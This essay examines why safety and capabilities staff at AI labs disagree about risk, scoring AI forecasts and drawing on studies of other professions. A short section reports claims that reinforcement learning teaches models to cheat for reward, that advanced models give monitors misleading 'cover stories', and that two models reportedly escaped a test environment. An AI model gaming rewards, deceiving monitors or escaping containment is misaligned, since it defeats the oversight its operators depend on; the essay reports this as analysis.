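The number of capabilities staff on the list doesn't show that they are as worried as safety staff, because it depends partly on how many of them the companies employ. Suppose 60 of a lab's 200 safety staff sign, and 150 of its 1,500 capabilities staff. Capabilities staff make up 71% of these signatories, but only 10% of them signed, compared with 30% of safety staff. Calculating the real rates would require the signatories' roles and the number of people in each role at each company.

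### Doubts about the strongest internal models

In the November 2026 article on staff fears, Mills gave two technical reasons why many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the strongest unreleased models were safe to release. First, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also teaches capable models to get the reward by cheating. Second, the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, or give the people and programs monitoring it a misleading "cover story".

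Capabilities staff would know about both problems, since reinforcement learning is one of their main methods for improving models. But the article doesn't give its sources' jobs, so it can't show whether the two groups are equally worried. An employee can also oppose a release because the model might help hackers, without thinking it might cause human extinction.

People at both companies disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed. They also debated whether to keep the strongest models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

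It is unclear whether disagreement about a solution divides safety staff from capabilities staff. Selection may make safety staff more hopeful, because a researcher who is sure that nobody can control advanced AI has little reason to take a job trying. Safety staff could then have higher risk estimates than the average engineer but more faith in a solution than the most worried engineers. Coxon left the industry, while Hubinger stayed at Anthropic although he said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Their choices fit this idea, but two people are far too few to test it.

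Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's claim that senior people worry more. Both could be right if Marks was thinking of senior researchers, or if employees judge how worried executives are by their decisions. An executive who thinks the risk is high may keep training models because he expects a competitor to do so anyway, and staff who see only the decision may conclude that he isn't worried.

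### What each explanation predicts

Employees who change teams could help separate the explanations, because they keep the same employer and often the same shares.

| Explanation | When a gap should appear | Someone who moves from capabilities to safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure to different evidence | Gradually, as each group does its own work | Becomes more worried after she moves and sees the safety team's evidence |
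| Selection | On the first day | Was already more worried before she asked to move |
| Rewards within the team | Gradually, as people learn what colleagues respect | Becomes more worried after she moves, even if she learns nothing new |

Researchers who move from a capabilities team to a safety team may change their views because of the evidence they see or because of the rewards there, so transfers alone can't separate the two explanations. If people who stayed on a capabilities team became as worried by the safety evidence as the safety staff who study it, rewards within the safety team would probably not be the main cause.

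The limited evidence on status is mixed. In video testimonies reported by The Jerusalem Post, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected the videos, so it probably attracted people with this complaint. If they are right, safety staff hold high risk estimates despite the company's rewards rather than because of them. But most people care more about their close colleagues' opinions than about recognition from the whole company, and safety colleagues may respect someone who finds a serious danger.

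Selection is the simplest explanation for a gap in worry between safety and capabilities staff. People worried enough to want safety work apply for it, so the two groups would differ from the start. Selection less easily explains strong worry among people such as Coxon and Clyde, who chose to train models. They could still have been worried when they joined, and perhaps took the job because they thought a careful company should build AI first.

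### Is shared exposure narrowing the gap?

In 2026, some capabilities staff spoke about danger in much the same terms as safety staff. The timing is consistent with both groups having been exposed to the same events. According to Fortune, the July letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. Employees in every role would have heard those reports. Capabilities staff may also have had more to learn from them, since safety researchers had been studying deceptive behaviour in models for years.

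Seeing the same evidence may not bring two groups' risk estimates closer together. Suppose that safety staff start at 20% and capabilities staff at 5%, and that both see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Safety staff should move to 43% and capabilities staff to about 14%. Both groups have interpreted the evidence the same way and become more worried, but the gap between them has grown from 15 points to 29. For the gap to stay at 15 points, capabilities staff would have to reach 28%, which means treating the same evidence as more than seven times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. So when capabilities staff express more worry, the gap could be growing, shrinking or staying the same.

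Part of the change in 2026 may also have been that worry became easier to express, not more common. Once their companies had endorsed the letter, engineers could say in public what they had said only in private. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". The labs were also hiring fast, and may have recruited engineers who were already more worried than those who joined in 2022.

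My best reading of this evidence would be a guess about direction only.

Capabilities staff probably became more worried during 2026, since several described surprise at the pace of progress. Max Kaufmann, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote under the letter that things were moving much faster than he had expected even a year before. It is unknown whether their views moved closer to those of safety staff.

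To find out why safety and capabilities staff disagree, a survey would have to ask both groups at one company the same question about catastrophe, with the same time limit, anonymously and on at least two dates. It would need to record each person's team and the year they joined, so that differences caused by new hires aren't mistaken for changes of mind, and to follow people who resign. Surveying recruits before they start would also show how much of the gap existed before they joined.

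The samples don't need to be very large. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, surveying 150 people from each group each time could detect a change in the gap of about 6.5 points. Asking the same people twice would make the survey more sensitive. Anthropic's August poll already covered every department, so adding one question and breaking down the answers by team could have given the first proper measurement of the gap.

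## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate

Forecasts whose dates have passed provide another test of the three explanations. If insiders expect fast progress because they have seen real evidence, their forecasts should be more accurate than those of equally able outsiders. If they expect it only because their shares or standing depend on it, their forecasts should be no more accurate than anyone else's, and should mostly err by being too early.

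Ideally, lab staff, academics and professional forecasters would all answer the same questions on the same day. That is rare, so most comparisons are between forecasts of different things made at different times. One rough way to put them on a common scale is:

**forecast ratio = predicted wait ÷ actual wait**

A forecaster who expected to wait ten years for something that took five has a ratio of 2. A ratio above 1 means AI moved faster than the forecaster expected, and a ratio below 1 means it moved more slowly.

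### AI researchers in general

The October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives the best record for the field as a whole. It leans towards academia, because people in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, including these:

| Task | Date with a 50% chance | Outcome by December 2026 |
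| --- | --- | --- |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2025 | Reached by 2024, perhaps in 2023 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Very probably reached |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2033 or earlier | Reached in April 2026, judging by pace |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not reached |
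| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Reached in September 2026 |

The dates for Python are from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The review also notes that researchers asked in 2022 had expected to wait until about 2027. For the race, Fortune (2026) reported that a humanoid robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. At that pace, 5 km takes about 12 minutes, and the men's road record is just under 13.

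The largest error concerned mathematics. Respondents expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a problem like the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The solution may not count, because the survey's task allowed no human help and a mathematician says that OpenAI used his unpublished method, which OpenAI denies having seen. If it does count, the wait was just under three years and the forecast ratio is about 9.

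The wording of the questions can't explain an error that large. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for a date and the other half for the probability by a given date. For machines outperforming people at every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34 years, twice as long.

But so far, long-range forecasts can only have been proved wrong by AI progressing faster than expected. Researchers expected a robot to be able to wire a house by about 2040, and if none does until 2060, they will have been 20 years too optimistic, but we can't know that yet. For other tasks, it is hard to say when AI has succeeded. Respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the best journals by 2045, but it had to do so routinely and think of the theorems itself, whereas the most famous AI proofs of 2026 settled questions that people had posed.

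Researchers' earlier forecasts were fairly good. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that researchers had expected AI to reach 9 of the survey's narrow milestones by early 2023, and that it had reached 10. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities they gave and what happened, was 0.19, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Someone who expected everything 1.5 times sooner than the typical researcher would have done worse, scoring 0.27, as would someone who expected everything 1.5 times later, scoring 0.26.

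### Superforecasters and subject experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three about language-model benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

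Multiplying the results for the four questions, as if they were independent, makes the outcomes about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This exaggerates the experts' advantage, because the same improvement in language models led to all four outcomes. If the four are counted as one question, the outcome is two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

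The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. As with AI, experts were more optimistic about green technology, but this made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts may be optimistic about technology in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. These experts were not a sample of lab staff, so the tournament tests knowledge of a subject more than access to unreleased models.

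Experts and superforecasters may have underestimated AI progress again in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their predictions of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so AI had nearly reached both medians with more than seven months of the year left.

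People who follow AI closely have done better. In late 2024 the forecasting group Sage invited anyone to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the median forecasts were mostly close. Respondents expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Cotra, who took the same survey, reported in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

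### Amodei's forecast about code

The best-known dated forecast by a lab leader is from March 2025, when Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. A photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) gives the twelve-month forecast with "will" instead of "may".

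Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took him to mean the whole industry's, and found the forecast nowhere near true after six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the forecast more charitably, as being about code at Anthropic. Its best guess after seven months was that AI wrote around half of the code that staff added to the company's shared projects, though some teams had reached 90%.

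In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). If both accounts are right, Anthropic passed 90% between seven and ten months after the forecast. The middle of Amodei's range, 4.5 months, gives a forecast ratio of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Amodei was months too early, but he was right that the change was close. One blogger had saved the quotation for a year expecting to laugh at it, but instead thought that 90% might by then be true of new code everywhere (Daring Fireball, *Claim Chowder*, 2026).

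Amodei, as an insider, should have found this question easy, because he knew what Anthropic's unreleased models could do and could encourage his staff to use them. The Redwood researcher had neither advantage, but he predicted that Amodei would be wrong. He estimated that he had beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he had given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei had. He read Amodei as giving a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure, which implies that his own probability of failure was above 70%.

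Amodei's later comments on his forecast fit the incentive explanation better than the forecast itself does. In October 2025 he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when his interviewer checked, he changed this to "on many teams, you know, not uniformly". Redwood Research pointed out that he had an incentive to seem right and to make progress look fast. Only Anthropic can measure the figure, so outsiders depend on Amodei to assess his own forecast.

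### Other hits and misses

Jessica Taylor, who wrote *The AI Timelines Scam*, also scores other people's forecasts. Most of the table's entries come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, with outcomes from 2026 added.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Miss, too early |
| Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, 2025 | AI will be able to cause a very serious incident in 2025 | Probably a miss, too early |
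| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic, 2025 | Models will work alone for eight hours by mid-2026 | Hit if succeeding half the time is enough |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI will make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | Miss, too late |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system will do more than four of an agreed list of hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Hit |
| Jessica Taylor, 2023 | AI will still fail word puzzles in 2025 that people find easy | Miss, too late |
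| President of the Clay Mathematics Institute, 2025 | AI is very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize problems | Miss, too late |

Whether Schrittwieser's forecast was accurate depends on how reliable the work has to be. Early in 2026 a model could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but only half the time. At 80% reliability, METR's figure in May was about three hours. OpenAI's forecast is the most surprising. The company expected only very small discoveries in the year that its own agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, so it does not always exaggerate for investors.

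Lab leaders were less accurate about how quickly AI would change ordinary work. Several had said that AI agents would start to do people's jobs in 2025. Newport pointed out in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that nothing like Claude Code had appeared for other kinds of work, and described an agent that spent 14 minutes failing to pick an option from a menu on a property website. Mark Zuckerberg's forecast is harder to score because he qualified it so heavily that few outcomes could have proved him wrong. According to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), he said in April 2025 that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project, probably within a year.

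Academic sceptics' forecasts are often even vaguer, though Marcus, a retired psychology professor at New York University, deserves credit for naming tasks and a date. Andrew Ng of Stanford says that AI able to do any intellectual task is decades away, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Both forecasts could be right, but neither can be proved wrong soon. The mathematician Daniel Litt took more of a risk. He gave odds of 3 to 1 against AI being able, within five years, to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* for $100,000 or less each. That bet made sense for him only if he thought the chance was below 25%.

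80,000 Hours judged that company leaders had been "among the most right about recent progress, even if they've been too optimistic". The cases support this when leaders are compared with the typical AI researcher or the superforecasters of 2022. Amodei was wrong by months, while researchers were wrong about mathematics by more than two decades. But Musk was badly wrong, and it is doubtful whether leaders beat outsiders who pay close attention, such as the Redwood researcher or the people who answered Sage's survey.

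Two larger forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, and Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might handle most software engineering within six to twelve months.

### Lucky guesses and habitual optimists

People remember forecasts that came true. If 200 researchers each made ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, about two of them would get at least nine right, and journalists would want to interview those two. Shane Legg's 2009 estimate of 2028 for AGI attracts attention now because that date looks plausible. People who were equally confident in 2009 that AGI would arrive by 2020 get little attention.

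Lists of forecasts for a particular year have the opposite problem. As Taylor noted, people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot to happen, so most of the errors on such a list will be optimists' errors. Forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem show how misleading this can be. The AI engineer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one in 2025, which Taylor correctly marked false. On Metaculus (2024), a public forecasting site, the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, though their forecast also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The AI researchers' date was 2050. McLau's forecast was the closest of the three by many years, but it was the only one to fail on a 2025 scorecard.

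When progress is fast, a forecaster who always expects fast progress can look well informed. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the forecaster's errors are mostly in one direction. As Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains, if someone gives sound dates by which events have a 50% chance of happening, those dates should be too early about as often as too late. Lab leaders' wrong forecasts have mostly been too early, though OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was an exception. The AI Futures Project, whose leader used to work at OpenAI, also predicted dates that were too early at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in its scenario, so a year of predicted progress would have taken about 18 months.

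### Accuracy about speed and accuracy about danger

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is weak evidence that someone's risk estimate is right. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The Redwood researcher whose forecast was more accurate than Amodei's had expected slower progress, but he also put the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%.

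Risk estimates can't yet be scored. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10%, spread evenly, gives any one year about a 99% chance of passing safely, while someone who puts it at 0.1% gives that year a 99.99% chance. A safe year therefore gives an observer almost no reason to prefer one estimate to the other. Brundage's forecast of dangerous capabilities in 2025 was closely related to risk and could be checked. It seems to have been too early, but one forecast about one year is weak evidence about the accuracy of anyone's view of the century.

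### What the record does to each explanation

People who expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts than the average AI researcher. Rewards alone would not have made them more accurate, so their record is evidence against the idea that insiders' timelines come from rewards alone. Rewards may still explain why lab leaders, when wrong, tend to predict progress too early, and why Amodei was slow to admit his errors.

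The forecasting record only partly supports the exposure explanation. If private information mattered most, insiders should have their largest advantage on short-range questions about their own companies, but an outsider did better on the best-documented question of that kind. The outsiders with good records had mostly followed public evidence closely, which fits the version of the explanation in which attention matters more than private information.

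Selection can give a group a good forecasting record even if its members learn nothing at work. In the earlier example of 1,000 new researchers, 60% of those who joined the labs and 18% of those who stayed in academia expected AGI within ten years. If AGI did arrive within ten years, lab staff would have been right more than three times as often as academics, but only because of beliefs they held before they were hired.

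Accurate forecasts can't show whether researchers learned the truth at a lab or were hired there because they already believed it. They also can't yet show whether a forecaster is well informed or habitually optimistic, because both kinds of forecaster make the same predictions while progress is fast. If progress slowed, well-informed forecasters should start to give later dates, while habitual optimists would keep expecting the next breakthrough within a year.

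## Studies that separated the three causes in other professions

Researchers have studied whether working as an economist, toxicologist, banker or philosopher changes people's views, attracts people who already hold those views, or rewards people for holding them. Some had data that is missing for AI researchers, such as records of what people did before their training began.

### Economics students

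Economists often assume that people act out of self-interest, and critics have long suspected that teaching this makes students more selfish. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) gathered evidence for this in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* Some of it came from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Economics majors betrayed their partners significantly more often than other students, according to Etzioni's (2015) summary. Academic economists were also more likely to give nothing to charity, according to Conversable Economist's *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person?* (2014).

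Frank and colleagues acknowledged that economists might have been more selfish before they studied economics. They therefore questioned students in two economics classes and an astronomy class at the start and end of a term, asking, for example, whether they would return a lost envelope of cash. Answers became more cynical in the economics class whose teacher stressed self-interest. But this was only one class, and the students had no real money at stake when they answered.

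Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, used records of 96,783 real donation decisions by 28,586 students at the University of Zurich over five semesters. Every semester, students could tick one box to give 7 francs to a loan fund for needy students and another to give 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. New students made their first decision before their first lecture, so that decision was in effect a measurement at entry.

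| Stage | Economics students who gave | Other students who gave | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First decision, before any lectures | 68% | 73% | 5 points |
| First two years, including that decision | 67% | 71% | 4 points |
| Rest of the first degree | 56% | 70% | 14 points |
| Doctorate | 61% | 61% | Under 1 point |

By their third year, many of the economics students had failed an exam and left, and the rest had chosen between economics proper and business. In their first two years, 73% of those who later chose economics gave money, compared with 61% of those who later chose business. The less generous students were mostly future business students, so the difference existed before they specialised. A survey of third-year students alone would have suggested that economics makes people much less generous.

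To remove such differences, Frey and Meier compared students with themselves over time, using the 7,129 who had changed their decision at least once. They found no significant effect of economics training, but the estimate was imprecise, so this is weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests. For a student with a 62% chance of giving, the estimate implies a chance of about 58% after eight semesters of economics (95% confidence interval roughly 46% to 68%). When they measured training by stage of study instead, they estimated a slight increase in giving. The study clearly shows that selection occurred, but a moderate training effect remains possible.

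*Why Are Economics Students More Selfish than the Rest?* (2009) used similar records from the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less than other students, and their economics courses did not seem to change how much they gave. However, students in other subjects gave less after taking economics courses. The majors may already have had the outlook the courses taught, leaving little for the courses to change.

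Even brief teaching can change the behavior of people who did not choose the subject for its outlook. Frey and Meier cite an experiment that Blais and Young ran during a Canadian election. Students heard a 10- to 12-minute introduction to an economic theory of voting, and their turnout fell by 7 percentage points.

A researcher who joins a frontier lab because she already expects AGI soon is like an economics major. A lawyer or security engineer who joins for the salary is more like a chemistry student who takes one economics course, and exposure may change her views more. The comparison is limited because donating 12 francs is different from making a forecast, and lectures on self-interest don't provide new evidence the way an unreleased model does.

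The Zurich study also shows how hard it is to observe people before any exposure. Students from high schools that specialised in economics were about 4 percentage points less likely to give, other things being equal. The schools may have changed them, or they may have chosen those schools because of how they already thought. The same problem arises with Anthropic's founders, because they had learned about scaling at OpenAI before they started the company.

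### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists who work for industry tend to think chemicals are safer than other toxicologists do, which is the opposite of what people say about AI insiders and risk. Nancy Kraus (later Neil) and two colleagues found this difference in a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology, published in 1992. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises the survey and calls the difference an "affiliation bias".

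*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) gives the American percentages and reports a similar survey of 312 British toxicologists. The table shows how many agreed with two statements about animal tests.

| Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans (US) | 22% | 49% | 53% |
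| The same statement (Britain) | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Britain) | 52% | 37% | 50% |

British toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests more than academic toxicologists did, but this greater trust disappeared when a test found cancer. Neil and colleagues describe the same pattern in the United States. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern, because a company that sells chemicals benefits if people trust the tests its products pass and doubt the ones they fail.

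Exposure could produce the same answers. Animals in these tests receive very large doses, and 86% of all the British toxicologists thought such doses could cause cancers that would not occur at lower doses. Those in industry had more experience of testing, so they may have known more about its faults.

Other answers suggest selection. British academics were much more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs, alcohol and suntanning. A chemical company has little to gain from its staff thinking suntanning is safe, so the difference may arise because people who worry less about hazards in general are more willing to work in the industry.

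The different shares of women in the two groups can't explain much of the disagreement between them. Women rated most hazards as riskier than men did, and they made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of those in industry. But even if women were 20 points more likely than men to call a hazard serious, this would create a gap of only 3 points between the groups, and several of the gaps exceeded 15 points.

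Slovic and colleagues concluded that finding the causes would take further research. A single survey, taken after people have chosen an employer, cannot separate the three explanations, however many questions it includes. The British gap on the cancer question was also small enough that it could be due to chance. In a Canadian survey that Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues described in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, only about 21 of the 150 toxicologists worked in private industry.

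The surveys show that people who work in an industry don't always rate its risks higher than other people do. Chemical companies probably attract few people who are afraid of chemicals, whereas Anthropic hired many of its early staff from a community that was afraid of AI.

### What mortgage traders did with their own money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later believed that the staff who handled these securities had sold them knowing that house prices would crash. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at the homes the staff bought for themselves.

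A manager's job may reward her for telling clients that house prices will keep rising, but it does not reward her for risking her own savings on that claim. Suppose she buys an $800,000 second home with $160,000 of her own money and borrows the rest. If the price falls by 20%, she loses her whole stake. If she privately expects a crash, she should avoid the purchase, whatever she says at work.

Cheng and colleagues selected 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts were a useful comparison because many worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses.

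The managers were no more likely than the others to sell homes in 2004–2006, when prices were still rising quickly. In 2005, they made about 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive replacement per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The difference between the managers and the analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse than in New York. From 2000 to 2010, the managers' buying and selling left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they started with.

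Higher incomes explain some of this buying, because the managers' pay rose faster than the analysts' during the boom. But managers who knew the boom would end should have spent cautiously relative to their income, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign that they did. Some managers could have protected themselves by betting against housing in ways the records don't show, although such bets were difficult and costly.

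The purchases are good evidence that most of these managers were sincerely optimistic, but they don't show where the optimism came from. Managers who worked for the sellers of the securities did worse with their own homes than those who worked for the buyers, as we would expect from self-persuasion. But optimists may have preferred jobs in selling, and colleagues who had watched prices rise for years may have reassured one another. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests can't distinguish between reasons for missing the bubble.

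In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. These lawyers knew the housing market but did not work in mortgage securities, so the managers do not seem to have lacked information about housing.

This is an uncomfortable parallel for insiders at AI labs, because the managers had better access than the public and their own money at stake, yet were sincerely wrong. But the managers were wrong about a product they were selling as safe, unlike a safety researcher who warns the public that her employer's product could kill them. The parallel is closer for predictions of short timelines, which help to sell a lab's shares.

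### Debaters who had to argue one side

When a person chooses to defend a view, it is hard to know whether defending it changed her beliefs. University debating competitions avoid this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions.

Debaters learned the topic and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before they spoke, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. In a debate about whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British people polled in 2018 saw more disadvantages than advantages for Britain in the Schengen Area. The debaters could win money for accurate answers, which gave them a financial reason not to exaggerate.

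At the start of each competition, the two sides' factual beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7 percentage points, and each side thought the facts that helped its case were more likely to be true. Debaters also became more confident that teams on their side would win in other rooms. Hearing an hour of opposing arguments did not clearly reduce the effects. The gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points after the debate, and most of it remained the next day.

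At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues offered debaters a prize for accuracy, randomly set at either 5 or 50 euros. The larger prize made no clear difference. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as the others on factual questions, but were just as biased in their confidence that their side would win.

The debating study by Schwardmann and colleagues provides the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a role can change sincere beliefs, because debaters were randomly assigned to sides, which rules out selection. The study does not fully separate rewards from information. Debaters spent their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this explained part of the effect. A debater who has thought of five arguments for a motion and two against it may reasonably conclude that the motion is right, even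 though the search was biased.

Lab staff may search in a similar way, since capabilities and safety staff look for different things in the same models. Debaters who already agreed with their assigned side also received higher scores. If sincere advocates are more persuasive, employers have a reason to prefer them, and this selection would add to any effect the role itself has on their beliefs.

We can't simply scale the 7 points up from 15 minutes to a career, because the effect might build over years or level off after a week. A debater also knows that her side was assigned by a coin toss, whereas an employee can tell herself that she chose hers for good reasons.

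### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion believe in God far more often than other philosophers. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 72% of the 47 specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of all 931 respondents (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014, *What Do Philosophers Believe?*).

A believer could take this as a sign that the people who know the arguments best find them convincing, while an atheist could reply that religious people are more likely to study religion. If selection explained the whole difference, about 25% of theists and 1.6% of everyone else would have specialised in the subject, a ratio of about 15 to 1. That effect would be strong but not absurd, since atheists have little reason to spend a career on arguments for a God they don't believe in.

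The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion how they came to the field and whether their views had changed. In *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), she reported that upbringing and education clearly influenced them, and that many had been religious before they became philosophers. Others had lost or gained faith along the way. Her evidence favours selection as the main cause, but it relies on the philosophers' memories of their own motives. A survey that recorded students' beliefs before they chose a specialism would provide stronger evidence.

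Prior beliefs can also affect how people judge the same arguments. In another survey, De Cruz and Johan De Smedt found that theist philosophers rated arguments for God's existence as stronger than atheist philosophers did. Studying a subject for longer may therefore not lead people who started with different beliefs to agree. Incentives may also matter, because some religious colleges require their staff to hold certain beliefs.

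In safety research, as in philosophy of religion, sceptics have little reason to enter the field, so agreement among specialists is weaker evidence that they are right. But experiments can show whether a model deceives its testers, while philosophers of religion have no comparable way to settle their dispute.

### How far these results carry over to AI

The most informative studies either measured people before they entered a profession or assigned their roles at random. Studies of private purchases could test whether people sincerely held their beliefs, but not why they held them. Studies that compared specialists or employees with outsiders at a single point in time found a striking gap, but left several plausible explanations for it.

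Selection appeared in both studies that followed economics students, and it is the most likely explanation for the philosophers' views. Exposure had a clearer effect on people who had not chosen the subject for its outlook. Being paid or scored to defend a position can change sincere beliefs, but the effect on debaters was modest, about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Selection is therefore a reasonable first guess when a profession's members hold unusual views, but the other causes aren't necessarily rare, since none of these studies measured all three in the same people.

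These studies are a poor basis for estimating what share of the disagreement about AI comes from selection. Researchers tend to study professions they already suspect of bias, and journals are more likely to publish large effects. The studies also measured different things, from small donations to religious belief, and none concerned a technology that was changing as quickly as AI.

The share of the gap due to selection depends on whom an employer hires. In the earlier example, 20% of new researchers and 60% of lab staff expected AGI within ten years, and selection explained the whole gap. If the labs had instead hired at random and the work had convinced half of the doubters, the staff figure would still have been 60%, but exposure would have explained the whole gap. As a lab grows, its hiring could change so that selection explains less of the gap and exposure explains more, so even a correct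 estimate of selection's share at one lab could soon be out of date.

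## What data would separate the three causes among AI researchers

A single survey of lab staff could give the same result whether selection, exposure or incentives caused it. To separate the three causes, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, or find cases where what people see or earn changed for reasons other than their own choices.

### Three histories behind one result

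Suppose a survey finds that 60% of researchers at frontier labs expect AGI within ten years, compared with 18% to 20% of researchers elsewhere. As in the earlier example, "believers" are the researchers who expect AGI within ten years.

If selection explains everything, 60 of every 100 recruits were believers when they joined, and nobody has changed their mind since. If exposure explains everything, only 20 were believers when they joined, and half of the other 80 became believers through their work. If incentives explain everything, 20 were believers when they joined, 60 say they are believers while the lab employs them, and that number falls once the reward ends. In this last case, staff may privately disagree with what they say, or they may have persuaded themselves that it is true.

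| Share of believers | Selection | Exposure | Incentives: insincerity | Incentives: self-persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At entry | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Now, according to what staff tell their employer | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Now, in private | 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| After the reward ends | 60% | 60% | 20% | Below 60%, perhaps after a delay |
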